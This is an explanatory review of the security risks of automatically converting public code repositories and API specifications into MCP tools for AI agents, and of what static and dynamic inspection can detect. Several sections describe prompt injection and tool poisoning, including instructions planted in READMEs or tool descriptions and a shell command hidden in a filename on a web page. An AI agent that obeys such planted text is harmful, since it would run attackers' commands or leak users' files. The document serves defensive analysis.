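# Security risks of automatically turning public code repositories and APIs into AI agent tools, and what inspection can catch

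## How a public repository or API becomes an agent tool

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software and acting on the results. The model itself produces only text. To read a file, query a database or send a payment, it has to call a tool, a function that the surrounding software presents to it as a name, a description and a list of parameters. Little existing software comes in that form. Most of it is in public code repositories, written for human programmers, or behind APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. An agent can use such a program through a wrapper, a layer of code that exposes the program's functions as tools.

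Many people still write wrappers by hand, but developers have more recently built generators that take the address of a repository, or a file describing an API, and return a set of working tools within minutes. A programmer who writes a wrapper has to read at least some of the underlying code and may notice a problem in it. When a generator produces the wrapper, no programmer has to read the code. The security questions are what can go wrong when nobody has read it, and how many of those problems automated inspection can find.

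### What the model sees

Most agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that dates from November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. It may run on a remote machine or, very often, as an ordinary program on the user's own computer. The client is the part of the agent application that talks to servers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tools, lays down an exchange that runs like this:

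1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool. The client puts the names, descriptions and parameter lists into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers.
3. The model picks a tool and emits a call, which consists of the tool's name and a value for each parameter.
4. The client passes the call to the server. The server runs the code behind the tool and returns the result, which the client hands to the model.

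The specification's example is a weather tool. Its definition contains a name, a one-line description (it gets the current weather for a location) and a single parameter, the location. When the model calls the tool for New York, the server returns 72°F and partly cloudy. The model doesn't receive the code that produced this result, because a tool definition has no field for the implementation. If the weather function also copied the user's documents to a stranger, the definition and the result could both stay the same.

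The model chooses tools based on text that the server's author wrote. Some definitions include annotations, which are optional notes on behaviour, such as a hint that the tool only reads data. The same author writes these, and the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server may also change the tools it offers, and the client will fetch the new definitions when it next requests the list.

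The server's author therefore gives the user text that the model reads and code that a machine executes. A generator takes in both from strangers well before any agent calls the finished tool.

### From a repository to a server

*Code2MCP* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that turns a GitHub repository into an MCP server through a chain of model-driven agents, each with one job. *ToolRosella* (Di, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a successor from an overlapping team, adds an extra check in the middle of the pipeline and a search stage at the start, so the user doesn't have to name a repository. The table shows the combined pipeline and marks where third-party material enters.

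| Step | What happens | Third-party code runs | Third-party text reaches a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search (ToolRosella only) | A model turns the user's request into search terms. GitHub returns up to 50 repositories, ranked mainly by stars, and the model assesses them. | No | Yes |
| Clone | The generator copies the chosen repository into a local workspace. | No | No |
| Analysis | DeepWiki, a tool that produces a readable account of a codebase, helps a model work out from code, comments and documentation which functions would make useful tools. | No | Yes |
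| Dependency installation | The generator builds a runtime environment from the repository's own list of packages or its container file. | Yes | Dependency files at most |
| Generation | A model writes the wrapper, the tool definitions and a set of tests from the analysis report. | No | Yes, through the report |
| Code check (ToolRosella only) | The generator compares the wrapper's imports with the functions that exist in the repository. A model rewrites whatever does not match. | No | Yes, when something needs repair |
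| Test run | The new server starts and the tests call its tools. | Yes | No |
| Review and repair | A model reads the error messages, the failing tests and the code, and plans a fix. The process returns to generation. | No | Yes |
| Packaging | The generator assembles the files and instructions. Code2MCP can also prepare a pull request, a proposal to add the wrapper to the original repository. | No | Nothing new |
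| Use by an agent | The agent calls the tools. | Yes | Yes |

ToolRosella's search uses stars as a proxy for community adoption, then assesses whether each candidate repository is complete enough to run and whether it fits the task. Neither criterion covers who wrote the code or what else it does. A user who supplies a link skips the search.

Installation is a security risk because installing a package can execute code that its author supplied, and a repository's dependencies bring in packages from many other authors. Code2MCP performs this step before analysis, so third-party code has already run by the time any model reads the repository. ToolRosella analyzes the repository before installation, but its analysis is designed to find reusable functions, not hostile ones.

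The repair loop connects the two channels. When code from the repository runs and produces an error message, a model reads the message and rewrites the wrapper, which then runs again. Whoever wrote the repository can therefore influence some of what the model reads while it writes code. Ouyang and colleagues ran their conversions in isolated environments and did not test hostile repositories, so their results describe how the pipeline handles ordinary, awkward scientific software.

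Ouyang and colleagues tested Code2MCP on 50 repositories, five from each of ten scientific and engineering fields. It converted 32. Of these, 24 passed the basic tests without help from the repair loop, and the other eight passed after the loop fixed them. Most of the 18 failures came from environments that the generator could not rebuild or interfaces that it inferred wrongly. Some repositories were poorly suited to conversion because they were either collections of scripts or programs designed for a person to use on screen.

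Di and colleagues used a larger set of 122 repositories and compared three ways of converting them:

| Method | Repositories converted |
|---|---|
| One model writing everything in a single pass | 10 (8.2%) |
| ToolRosella, first pass | 41 (33.6%) |
| ToolRosella, after three rounds of repair | 75 (61.5%) |
| Engineers using an AI coding assistant | 110 (90.2%) |

Dependency problems, such as missing modules and broken imports, caused 61 of the 81 first-pass failures. ToolRosella took about 7 minutes per repository, compared with about 32 for the engineers. Based on the description of the set-up, this comparison appears to cover the first pass, which left two thirds of the repositories unconverted.

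Both groups judge a conversion by whether the resulting tool works. It counts as a success when at least three of the repository's functions work through the new server, so a tool that does its advertised job and also does something unadvertised would pass. A failed conversion can still put the machine that attempted it at risk, because the generator has usually started installing packages, and may have run the code several times, before it gives up.

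Di and colleagues report an 84% success rate on scientific tasks for agents using ToolRosella's full pool of 1,580 tools. The pool comes from all 122 repositories, including those that the generator could not convert and human engineers finished. The success rate is therefore good evidence that wrapped repositories are useful to agents, which is why people will want generators, but it does not measure what a generator achieves alone.

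### From an API description to a server

A web API is easier to convert than a repository because many vendors publish an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable file that gives the name, description and parameters of each operation. An operation is an HTTP method, such as GET for reading or DELETE for deleting, applied to an address. Each operation's entry in the file maps almost directly onto a tool definition.

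In *From REST to MCP*, Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025) studied how people build such servers by hand, then built AutoMCP, a generator based on this principle. Its basic version needs no language model. It reads the specification, identifies which credentials the API requires, and writes one small function per operation that checks the input, attaches the user's credentials, sends the request and returns the response. The vendor's code stays on the vendor's machines, but the agent reads descriptions taken directly from the third-party specification, and the base address in that specification determines where requests go, along with the user's credentials.

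An optional stage called SpecFix repairs faulty specifications and brings in more outside material. It opens the vendor's documentation in an automated browser, which runs the scripts on those pages, and uses fixed rules to compare the documentation with the specification. For each mismatch, a model reads the relevant fragments and writes a correction.

Mastouri and colleagues tried the generator on specifications from 77 of the 80 APIs they had collected. They sampled 2,190 generated tools and called each one against the live service. Of these, 1,666 (76%) worked at first and 2,063 (94.2%) worked after repair. Faults tended to disable a whole API, typically because the specification declared the wrong kind of authentication or an unusable address, so one correction could fix dozens of tools. Three of 19 patches were wrong, and in two of those the model had filled in a placeholder address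 because the documentation did not contain the real one.

As with repositories, a tool succeeds if it does what is described in its definition. For tools that change data, the testers confirmed that the change had taken place, so a generated deletion tool passes if the record is gone.

Whether an agent should have a deletion tool is a separate decision, which people who build servers by hand appear to make. Mastouri and colleagues examined 116 servers from the official MCP catalogue as it stood in July 2025. Of the 114 whose tools they could list, 87 relied wholly on the vendor's web API, and 80 of those 87 (92%) were bare wrappers, whose tools pass parameters to the API and return its answer without adding any logic. These servers are still selective about which operations they expose. Across the 42 servers for which the vendor also published an OpenAPI specification, the median server exposed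 19% of the available operations. The median was 68% for small APIs and 6% for the largest. GitHub's official server had 51 tools, while the specification for its API lists 1,114 operations.

The omissions follow a pattern. Developers favour operations that read, list or analyse, and they leave out:

- deletion (the servers exposed under 7% of the 867 DELETE operations in the sample)
- operations that the vendor has marked as deprecated
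- authentication and authorization, which cover credentials, roles and permissions
- settings and the management of user accounts

The average server omitted between 89% and 95% of the API's operations for authentication, authorization, settings and user management. Mastouri and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate choice by developers. They infer it from the pattern of omissions and did not interview the developers, and a language model did much of the matching between tools and operations, with some error. Still, the omissions varied by category, whereas size alone would have reduced all categories about equally.

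One-to-one generation undoes this selection. The 77 specifications yielded 8,890 tools, with a median of 73 per API, including every deletion, permission change and account setting that a careful developer would have dropped. The permissions attached to the user's credentials still limit what a call can achieve, but the tool list no longer does. The extended version of AutoMCP filters the list using the categories that developers tend to omit. It does this mainly because models choose badly from very long lists. The filter removed 18.4% of the operations. It drops an operation only if every label on it belongs to an omitted category, so a deletion that is also labelled as inventory management, for example, stays in. After filtering and some merging, 6,768 tools remained.

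### How many tools there are, and who writes them

Only about 4.5% of the servers that Mastouri and colleagues studied were generated from specifications. Their corpus dates from mid-2025 and consists of official servers with at least ten GitHub stars, which one would expect to be the most carefully built.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, counted 177,436 public tools on 19,388 servers by February 2026, up from roughly 4,900 tools in January 2025. Tools that change something, as opposed to reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, a figure that includes automated installations and is a poor measure of the number of users.

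Counts of public MCP servers depend heavily on method, so percentages based on them need careful reading. Toeppe, Barrak and Ksontini (2026), in *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub*, searched GitHub up to October 2025 and kept only recently active projects with evidence of MCP in the code itself. This left 2,297 projects, 1,962 of which act as servers. Stein's total is about ten times as large. It covers four more months of fast growth and a second source, the Smithery registry, and it includes any server whose description lists clear tools and that a model classified as genuine.

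Stein looked for traces that AI coding assistants leave in a project's history, such as credits on individual changes or configuration files. Counting only traces from a project's first month, Stein found them in 28% of all servers and 36% of all tools. Among newly created servers, the share rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The method misses assistance that leaves no trace, so the true share is probably higher. It also counts a project on the basis of a single trace, so a server with one AI-written change counts the same as one written entirely by a model.

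AI assistance also differs from automatic generation, because a developer who works with a coding assistant may read every line. The 4.5% and the 62% are therefore not points on the same trend, and none of these counts separates out the servers that a repository generator produced without anyone reading the code. The counts do show that there are now too many servers for people to review them all by hand.

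### Terms for inspection

Automated inspection can be static or dynamic. Static inspection examines code or text without running it. Dynamic inspection runs the software and records what it does, such as which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. ToolRosella already uses a simple version of both to find malfunctions. It checks the wrapper's code without executing it, and it runs the server in a test and monitors it for errors. Security scanners use the same two approaches to look for harm.

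Recall is the share of malicious items that a scanner flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Suppose a collection holds 10 malicious tools and 1,000 harmless ones. A scanner with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 9 of the malicious tools and 50 of the harmless ones. Most of its 59 alarms are therefore false, and a reviewer who checks only those alarms will miss one malicious tool.

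## Threat model: what can go wrong at each step

A threat model describes what an attacker could steal or damage, who the attacker might be, and what access they would start with. Inspection results mean little without one, because the same code may be dangerous on a laptop that stores passwords but harmless in an empty container.

### What is at stake and who could cause harm

A local MCP server typically runs with all the permissions of the agent application that starts it. Users nevertheless install such servers from third-party repositories as opaque binaries, as *Codebase-Memory* (2026), a paper about a server for exploring code, points out. The assets within reach include:

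- credentials, such as passwords and access tokens in files or system settings
- files, which may hold source code, clinical records or genomic data
- the accounts behind an API key, which an attacker can misuse through the wrapper without ever seeing the key
- the computing budget, which a runaway job can exhaust

The machine that performs the conversion also holds assets, such as an API key if the generator calls a commercial model, or access to a GitHub account if the generator opens pull requests.

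A hostile author can publish a repository and wait for someone to convert it into a tool. Another attacker might take over an honest project, perhaps by stealing a maintainer's password, and gain its users and reputation. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), a study of JavaScript packages, notes that an account takeover doesn't require a new package, because the victims already trust the old one. An outsider with no control over the code may still be able to edit the documentation or the API specification, which generators use as input. Harm can also be unintentional, as when a careless author leaves a flaw in the code or an honest user's model passes a bad argument to a tool.

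This list differs slightly from the usual ones. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 16 threat scenarios under malicious developers, external attackers, malicious users and security flaws. Malicious users matter most for servers that many people share. When a converted repository runs on the user's own computer, the user is more likely to be the victim. Whoever writes the repository's documentation also matters more than usual, because a model reads that documentation while building the tools.

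### Four kinds of failure

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) identifies 57 threats across five components of an MCP system. For inspection, it is more useful to group threats into four broader categories, because a scanner has to look in a different place for each. The fault can lie in the code's purpose, a coding mistake, a particular call or the text that the model reads.

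**Malicious code** is code written to harm the person who runs it. It enters with the repository or one of its dependencies, and it can do damage without any mistake by a model, as long as it runs on a machine with something worth taking. This can happen when a package is installed or loaded, before there is a tool to call. When a developer installs a JavaScript package, the standard installer, npm, automatically runs the install scripts of that package and its dependencies with the user's full privileges. Only 2.2% of packages declare such scripts, according to figures that *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* cites, but an average package implicitly trusts 79 third-party packages. Python, the language that ToolRosella handles, has the same problem. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) analyzes 370 Python packages and records 155 instances of code that runs at installation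 and 25 of code that runs when another program loads the package.

Static inspection can in principle find malicious code in the files, but not code that the program downloads later. Dynamic inspection can observe the effects of malicious code if it acts during the inspection.

**Vulnerable code** has no hostile purpose but contains a flaw that an attacker can exploit with some influence over the input. The flaw may come from the original repository, or the model may introduce it when writing the wrapper. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) collected 24 published vulnerabilities in MCP software and traced 18 to insufficient checks on input. Seven were command injections, in which text that should be data reaches the operating system as a command. Two of the 24 were in Orval, a program that generates code from API specifications. A later section covers flaws in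 such generators. The collection includes only reported flaws, so it shows which mistakes recur but not how common they are.

One of the flawed programs was Anthropic's own server for Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Before version 2025.12.17, the server passed arguments to Git's command line without checking them. He et al. note that an attacker could reach this flaw through prompt injection, by planting instructions in text that the model reads. Taint analysis, a static method that traces untrusted input to dangerous operations, can in principle find such a path. Dynamic inspection will find it only if the tester supplies an input that triggers it.

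**Unsafe invocation** is a call to a working tool with arguments, or in a context, that causes harm. It usually arises at the last step, when an agent uses the tool, and it requires neither a hostile author nor a flaw. The developer Simon Willison argues that the danger is present whenever a model has tools and may read untrusted text, even if the user has installed no malicious server. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) uses a similar threat model, in which honest people built the agent application and the server, and the attacker can only send ordinary input or control outside content, such as a web page that the server fetches. Harmful data can then travel from the request into a sensitive operation, or from the outside content back to the model, where it may influence the next call.

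Static inspection can identify the tools that delete records or send money, but not whether the user wants a particular deletion, because that information isn't in the code. A check when the tool is called can compare the arguments with the task. MCP applications ask the user to confirm each call by default, but *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) documents automatic modes that skip this step. Huang and colleagues point out that even when applications ask, people who face frequent requests tend to approve them out of habit, and that in two popular applications the user has to scroll sideways to see the full value of a long parameter.

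**Tool poisoning** means putting instructions to the model in a tool's description or other metadata. A hostile server can supply them directly, or a generator can copy them from documentation. The attack works if the client puts the text into the model's context and the model follows it. A later section reports how often models do. The attack usually also needs a tool that can do the damage, such as one that opens files, but this need not be the poisoned tool. As Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains, the text reaches the model before it calls any tool, so asking the user to approve each call doesn't keep the text out. Static inspection can cover all the metadata, but it has to judge whether a sentence informs the model or directs it. Running the tool's code may reveal nothing, because the code itself can be harmless.

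The literature doesn't always separate these categories. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, for instance, also uses "tool poisoning" for hidden behaviour in a tool's code, which counts as malicious code here. Vulnerable code and unsafe invocation are also easy to confuse, since a bad argument can trigger either. A practical test is whether a programmer could remove the danger without stopping the tool from doing its job. Failing to check Git's arguments counts as vulnerable code because adding the checks leaves the tool working, while misuse of a deletion tool counts as unsafe invocation because the tool has to be able to delete.

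A tool's description can also be false, which can contribute to several of these failures. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a tool inconsistent if its claimed function differs from its actual one, or if running it has effects that the description omits. The paper's model-based checker flagged 9.93% of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. Some mismatches may be deliberate, but outdated documentation also causes them. If a description promises a file search and the code deletes the file, a well-behaved model will make a harmful call even if it has read no malicious instructions.

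The table places the four failures along the conversion pipeline. A dash means that the step adds nothing significant.

| Step | Malicious code | Vulnerable code | Unsafe invocation | Tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and clone | Arrives with the files | Arrives with the files | – | Hostile text arrives with the documentation |
| Analysis | – | – | The model proposes which functions to expose | Hostile text can enter the report |
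| Dependency installation | Can run for the first time | Flawed packages arrive | – | – |
| Generation and repair | Hostile text could lead the model to write harmful code | The model can omit checks or add flaws | Powerful functions become tools | Text from the report can become tool metadata |
| Test run | Can run | Stays hidden unless a test input triggers it | Tests can change real data | – |
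| Packaging | Spreads with the package | Spreads with the package | – | Spreads with the package |
| Conversion of an API specification | – | The wrapper can lack checks | Deletion and account settings become tools | Descriptions pass straight into the metadata |
| Use by an agent | Can run at start-up or during a call | An attacker can reach it through an argument | The harmful call happens | The text reaches the agent's model |

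### A file converter from start to finish

Suppose a photographer publishes a small program for managing pictures. One of its functions converts an image by inserting the file's name and a name for the converted copy into a text command. It passes that command to the shell, the part of an operating system that interprets typed commands, and the shell starts a conversion program. Because shells give some punctuation a special meaning, an attacker can write a filename that ends the command and begins another.

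This is safe enough for the photographer, who types the filenames themselves. Putting a command inside a filename gives them no extra power, because they could type the command directly.

A generator now converts the repository. Its analysis picks out the function as useful, and the installation runs without problems. The model writes a tool with two parameters and briefly describes it as converting an image to another format. A test converts a sample picture correctly, so the generator packages the server.

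Some weeks later, a user asks an agent to convert the pictures listed on a club's web page. A stranger has added an entry to the page with a shell command hidden in the filename. The model copies the filename into its tool call because the task seems to require it. The shell starts the converter, then runs the stranger's command with the user's permissions.

The photographer's function hasn't changed, but anyone who can edit the web page can now choose the filename, which the photographer used to choose. This makes the function vulnerable code. Taint analysis could flag it by tracing the filename to the shell, but the generator's test could not, because the sample picture had an ordinary name. The fix is to start the conversion program directly and pass the filename as a separate argument, so the shell never interprets it. He et al. recommend this for any wrapper around a system program.

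An unsafe invocation is still possible after the repair. If the web page persuades the model to save a converted picture under the name of the user's only copy of another photograph, the tool will overwrite that photograph while working as designed. Small changes to the same repository would produce the other two failures. If its documentation told AI systems to read the user's password file before each conversion, and the generator copied that sentence into the tool's description, the tool would be poisoned. A function that secretly sent every picture to the photographer would be malicious code.

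Code2MCP, by Ouyang and colleagues, includes several wrappers for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, among the examples of its output. The equation solver passes the model's text directly to a function called sympify. According to its help text, as displayed by SymPy Gamma, sympify uses Python's eval, which executes text as code, and shouldn't be used on unsanitized input. This poses little risk to a mathematician typing their own equations, but more to an agent that takes equations from a stranger's document. How much damage could follow depends on the environment in which the server runs.

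Another of the printed wrappers analyzes protein sequences. It first discards every character except the 20 amino acid letters, which leaves very little room for an attack. Ouyang and colleagues present both wrappers as examples of clean and robust code, and their success criterion doesn't distinguish between them.

### What automation changes

Hand-written wrappers can fail in all of these ways, but Di and colleagues argue that automatic conversion also moves the trust boundary, the line between what a system trusts and what it doesn't. Earlier scientific agents worked from closed sets of tools. SciToolAgent, for example, has more than 500 tools that people selected and integrated in advance, and CRISPR-GPT uses just four search tools. ToolRosella can draw on any suitable public repository, so the boundary now includes outside code that nobody has individually reviewed for how it behaves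 in deployment. Di and colleagues add that their pipeline ensures only that a tool runs. The tool may still open files it shouldn't, execute an unsafe command or use resources without limit when an agent calls it.

The argument is persuasive, although it may make the older inventories seem more secure than they were. Di and colleagues describe choosing tools by hand and making them work, which is not the same as auditing them for security. Still, automation removes human attention at several points.

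The first step is choosing a repository, where popularity takes the place of review. GitHub stars are a poor guide to whether anyone has read the code, as a later section explains. They also don't help against a takeover, because a project keeps its stars when an attacker gains control of it.

Installation then runs code that no one has read, so the timing of a check matters. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), which covers attacks on coding agents through setup instructions, describes a check that intercepts an installation command before the shell executes it. The check uses the same public databases as existing audit tools, but it can stop the installation, whereas a later audit can only report malicious code that has already run.

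A README, the introductory file in a repository, normally has no effect on what a program does. But ToolRosella uses it to produce the analysis report, so anyone who can add a sentence to the README may be able to influence the metadata. In an API conversion, the documentation can influence the metadata more directly because there is no intermediate report.

Each new version of a specification may prompt another conversion. *DeltaMCP* (2026), which proposes updating servers piece by piece, warns that regenerating a whole server overwrites any custom tools developers have added. Company servers often contain specialized security code, so a routine update could delete a check that someone wrote by hand.

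Once the server exists, passing its tests serves as approval, and nobody has to decide whether an agent should have the tool. The model writes the tests and the wrapper from the same report, so a mistaken assumption in that report can affect both.

Finally, one converted tool can serve many agents, and a flaw or poisoned description in it would spread to them too. Di and colleagues added ToolRosella's tools to three other agent systems without changing how those systems plan or reason. Average task success rose from 16.3% to 81.5% in RepoMaster, from 22.0% to 82.0% in OpenAgents, and from 1.3% to 77.9% in OpenClaw, which gives other developers a strong reason to reuse the tools. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in agents that write their own tools. Those tools have no external audit trail, and a dangerous one that proves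 useful tends to stay in the library. A newly generated wrapper also lacks the public history that someone could examine in a repository.

Neither group of developers measured how well its generator withstands attacks. Ouyang and colleagues say they did not try to systematically evaluate adversarial repositories or malicious payloads. Their isolated environments restricted file access and running time, and by default blocked outbound network access during validation. These measures protect the machine that performs the conversion, but they don't automatically apply to the finished server, which runs wherever a user installs it.

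Di and colleagues give a broader disclaimer, writing that automatic conversion raises governance and safety challenges and that they did not systematically evaluate these risks. They propose safeguards, such as confining each tool to approved folders and asking the user to confirm high-impact calls, but report no tests of whether these would stop an attack.

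## Theory: what static and dynamic inspection can establish

An automatic inspector could examine the unread code in each repository before conversion and reject harmful repositories. No such inspector can be right about every program, as was proved decades ago, but the proof does not rule out inspectors that are right about most programs.

### Why no perfect detector exists

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that if some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Behavioural properties concern what a program does, such as whether it can ever delete anything. A simple search can find the word "delete" in a file, but that only establishes what the text contains.

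The proof relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm answers this for every program. Now suppose that someone had a perfect detector for programs that send the user's password file to a stranger. It would solve the halting problem like this:

1. Take any program P.
2. Describe a new program that first runs P in a sealed environment, where P can't send anything, and sends the password file once P has finished.
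3. Give that description to the detector, without ever running the new program.

The new program leaks the file only if P finishes, so a perfect detector would also determine whether P finishes. No algorithm can do that for every P, so a perfect detector can't exist. Evans uses the same construction for viruses in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* and explains why the sealed environment is needed. Without it, P might do the harm itself and then run forever, so the detector's answer would no longer show whether P finishes.

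The computer scientist Fred Cohen had reached the result for viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs, with a shorter argument. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) imagined a program that runs the detector on itself and infects others only if the detector declares it clean, so either answer is wrong. According to Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, a later critic noticed a small gap, that the argument doesn't cover a detector that is itself a virus, and Cohen supplied a second proof based on the halting problem. The paper also describes a stronger result by David Chess and Steve White, that in theory there are viruses no program can detect without false alarms, even when analysts have a sample and understand it completely.

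It follows that any detector that always gives an answer will be wrong about some programs. Its developer can choose the kind of error, since flagging every program avoids all misses and flagging none avoids all false alarms. The developer can also let the detector return "don't know" and leave those programs to a human reviewer.

Detectors can still be useful, because the proofs need only one program that a detector gets wrong and don't establish how common such programs are. Selçuk and colleagues describe a detector that compares programs with templates of harmful behaviour, such as sending mass email. Doing this exactly is impossible in general, but in a test the detector found all 14 variants of two email worms and raised no false alarms on the harmless programs it could read. It missed the seven variants of a third worm because the prototype couldn't follow calls into a Microsoft library,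 which is an ordinary engineering problem unrelated to Rice's theorem.

The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. For instance, a program whose instructions never jump backwards always finishes, and anyone can check for backward jumps by reading the code. A generator could use this by writing wrappers in a restricted form that is easy to analyze. AutoMCP's basic version already comes close, with one small function per API operation. But this helps only with the wrapper, because the repository behind it comes in whatever form its author chose.

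The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. One could in principle simulate a real machine until it stops or repeats an earlier state, as Evans points out, but even 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2<sup>131,072</sup> different states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Selçuk and colleagues cite a proof that detecting viruses of limited length is possible but NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

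Defining "malicious" is a separate problem. In Evans's example, a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages may be malware, an ad blocker the user wanted, or a nuisance the user knowingly accepted in exchange for something else. The same problem applies to agent tools, since a backup tool and a data-stealing tool both send the user's files to a remote server.

### Static inspection as approximation

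Because exact answers are out of reach, static analysers settle for approximate ones. Taint analysis, for example, marks untrusted input as tainted and follows the mark from line to line. Here is a simplified version of the photographer's image converter:

```
1  name    = filename from the tool call
2  folder  = "/pictures/"
3  path    = folder + name
4  command = "convert " + path + " copy.png"
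5  run command in the shell
```

| Line | What the analyser records |
|---|---|
| 1 | The filename comes from outside, so `name` is tainted. |
| 2 | The programmer wrote this text, so `folder` is clean. |
| 3 | `path` contains tainted text, so it is tainted too. |
| 4 | `command` is tainted for the same reason. |
| 5 | Tainted text reaches the shell, so the analyser raises an alarm. |

The alarm is correct. Now suppose the photographer adds a check after line 1 that stops the program unless the filename consists only of letters, digits and a full stop. None of these characters can make the shell start a second command, so this flaw is gone. An analyser that doesn't understand the check will still carry the taint to line 5 and raise a false alarm. An analyser that treats any check as making the data safe would handle this case correctly, but it would miss a real flaw if the check only limited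 the filename's length.

The first analyser over-approximates by allowing for everything the program might do, along with some things it can't, so its errors are false alarms. The second under-approximates by leaving out some of the program's possible behaviour, so its errors are misses. Practical scanners usually do some of both. The number of false alarms a reviewer can tolerate depends partly on how rare harmful tools are, a calculation given in the later section on scanner tests.

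Taint analysis is better suited to vulnerable code than to malicious code. In *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar find that taint tracking is quite robust against attacks on benign software but faces many difficulties when the software itself is untrusted. A programmer who forgets a check has no reason to obscure the path from input to shell, but an attacker does. An attacker also may not need tainted input at all, since the harmful command can be part of the program from the start.

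Some code is hard to analyze even when nobody is hiding anything. A program may not select which module to load until run time, perhaps from a name in a configuration file, so the analyzer can't determine which code will run next. Scientific Python packages often run their heaviest computations in compiled libraries, where an analyzer built for Python can track the call and its result but not what happens in between. It must then treat the result as either tainted or clean, which again means risking false alarms or misses. Programs also fetch data, settings and updates while they run, and these can change after the inspection.

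Even complete source code may differ from what the machine executes. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) described a rigged one. In Cohen's summary, it detected when it was compiling the login program and added a backdoor for its author. It also detected new versions of itself and gave them the same ability, so the source code of both programs could look innocent. Thompson concluded, in a passage reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), that no amount of source code scrutiny protects a user from untrusted code. Reading a converted repository's Python files therefore gives less assurance when the packages they depend on arrive already compiled.

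### Dynamic inspection as sampling

Running the software avoids some of these problems, because an observer can see the effects of a compiled library as easily as those of a readable script. *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) concluded that static analysis alone might no longer be enough to detect malicious code and that dynamic analysis is a necessary complement.

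Dynamic inspection is limited because each run shows only what the program did on that occasion. If a harmful behaviour appears with probability *p* in any one run, a single run misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Probability per run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
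|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

If a tool misbehaves once in a thousand runs, a hundred test runs have a 9.5% chance of catching it. A tester who wants a 95% chance needs about 3,000 runs. If agents call the finished tool 10,000 times a day, it will misbehave about ten times a day. Generators write few tests for their own tools by comparison.

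The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that *p* is the same in testing as in use. Converting the same sample picture a thousand times is hardly better than converting it once. Code that behaves differently depending on its environment causes a more serious problem, because an inspector's runs usually share one kind of environment. If that environment suppresses a behaviour in the first run, it will probably do so in all the others. Then *p* can be zero under inspection but high on a user's laptop, and more runs of the same sort won't help. Non-malicious software can also vary in this way, for example by skipping a step when it finds no network connection.

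A tester can search for revealing inputs instead of repeating runs blindly. Selçuk and colleagues describe MineSweeper, a research tool that treats some inputs as unknowns and records, as a formula, the condition under which the program takes each branch. A solver then looks for input values that satisfy the formula and would lead the program down a path the tester hasn't seen. MineSweeper took 2 to 28 minutes to find the hidden behaviour and its trigger in each of the real malicious programs tested. It can't do this for every program, because the general problem is again undecidable.

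Cohen argued that detection by behaviour is also undecidable, since harmful programs use the same system services as legitimate ones. By Cohen's definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus. Evans is more hopeful about systems that intervene while a program runs. Such a system only has to recognize a forbidden action when the program attempts it, rather than predict it, and it can enforce a rule that blocks all network access without judging intent. The difficulty is writing rules that prevent harm without also preventing useful work.

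### Text addressed to a model

Everything so far concerns code, which has a semantics (a definition of what each instruction does). Taint analysis works on the five-line example because joining a clean text to a tainted one has a known result. A tool description has no such definition. Its effect depends on which model processes it, the rest of the context, and sometimes chance, since many models generate text partly at random. One model may follow a sentence that another ignores, and a model update can change the outcome, so whether a description is dangerous depends on the model as well as the text.

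The main obstacle to predicting how a tool description will affect a model is the number of contexts it can appear in, not Rice's theorem. A model with fixed limits on its context and output always finishes, so anyone can learn how it responds to a particular context by running it. But the description will appear alongside more combinations of user requests and other tools' descriptions than anyone can test. Testing therefore again covers only a sample, and results for one model don't necessarily apply to another.

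Inspecting the text without running the agent's model is no easier, because ordinary descriptions also give instructions. For example, "List the folders before you open a file" may be sensible advice for using a tool. A scanner can search for suspicious phrases or use another model to assess the text, but either method only estimates what the words are likely to do.

Taint analysis also can't reliably track data through the model, because any part of the model's output may depend on any part of its input. An analyser will flag nearly every call an agent makes if it treats the output as tainted whenever the context includes outside text, but it will miss every injected instruction if it treats the output as clean. For the image converter, the practical solution is to start the analysis after the model and treat each argument in the tool call as untrusted. This finds the flaw in line 5, but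 it can't show whether a hostile web page prompted the call.

### What machine-checked proofs add

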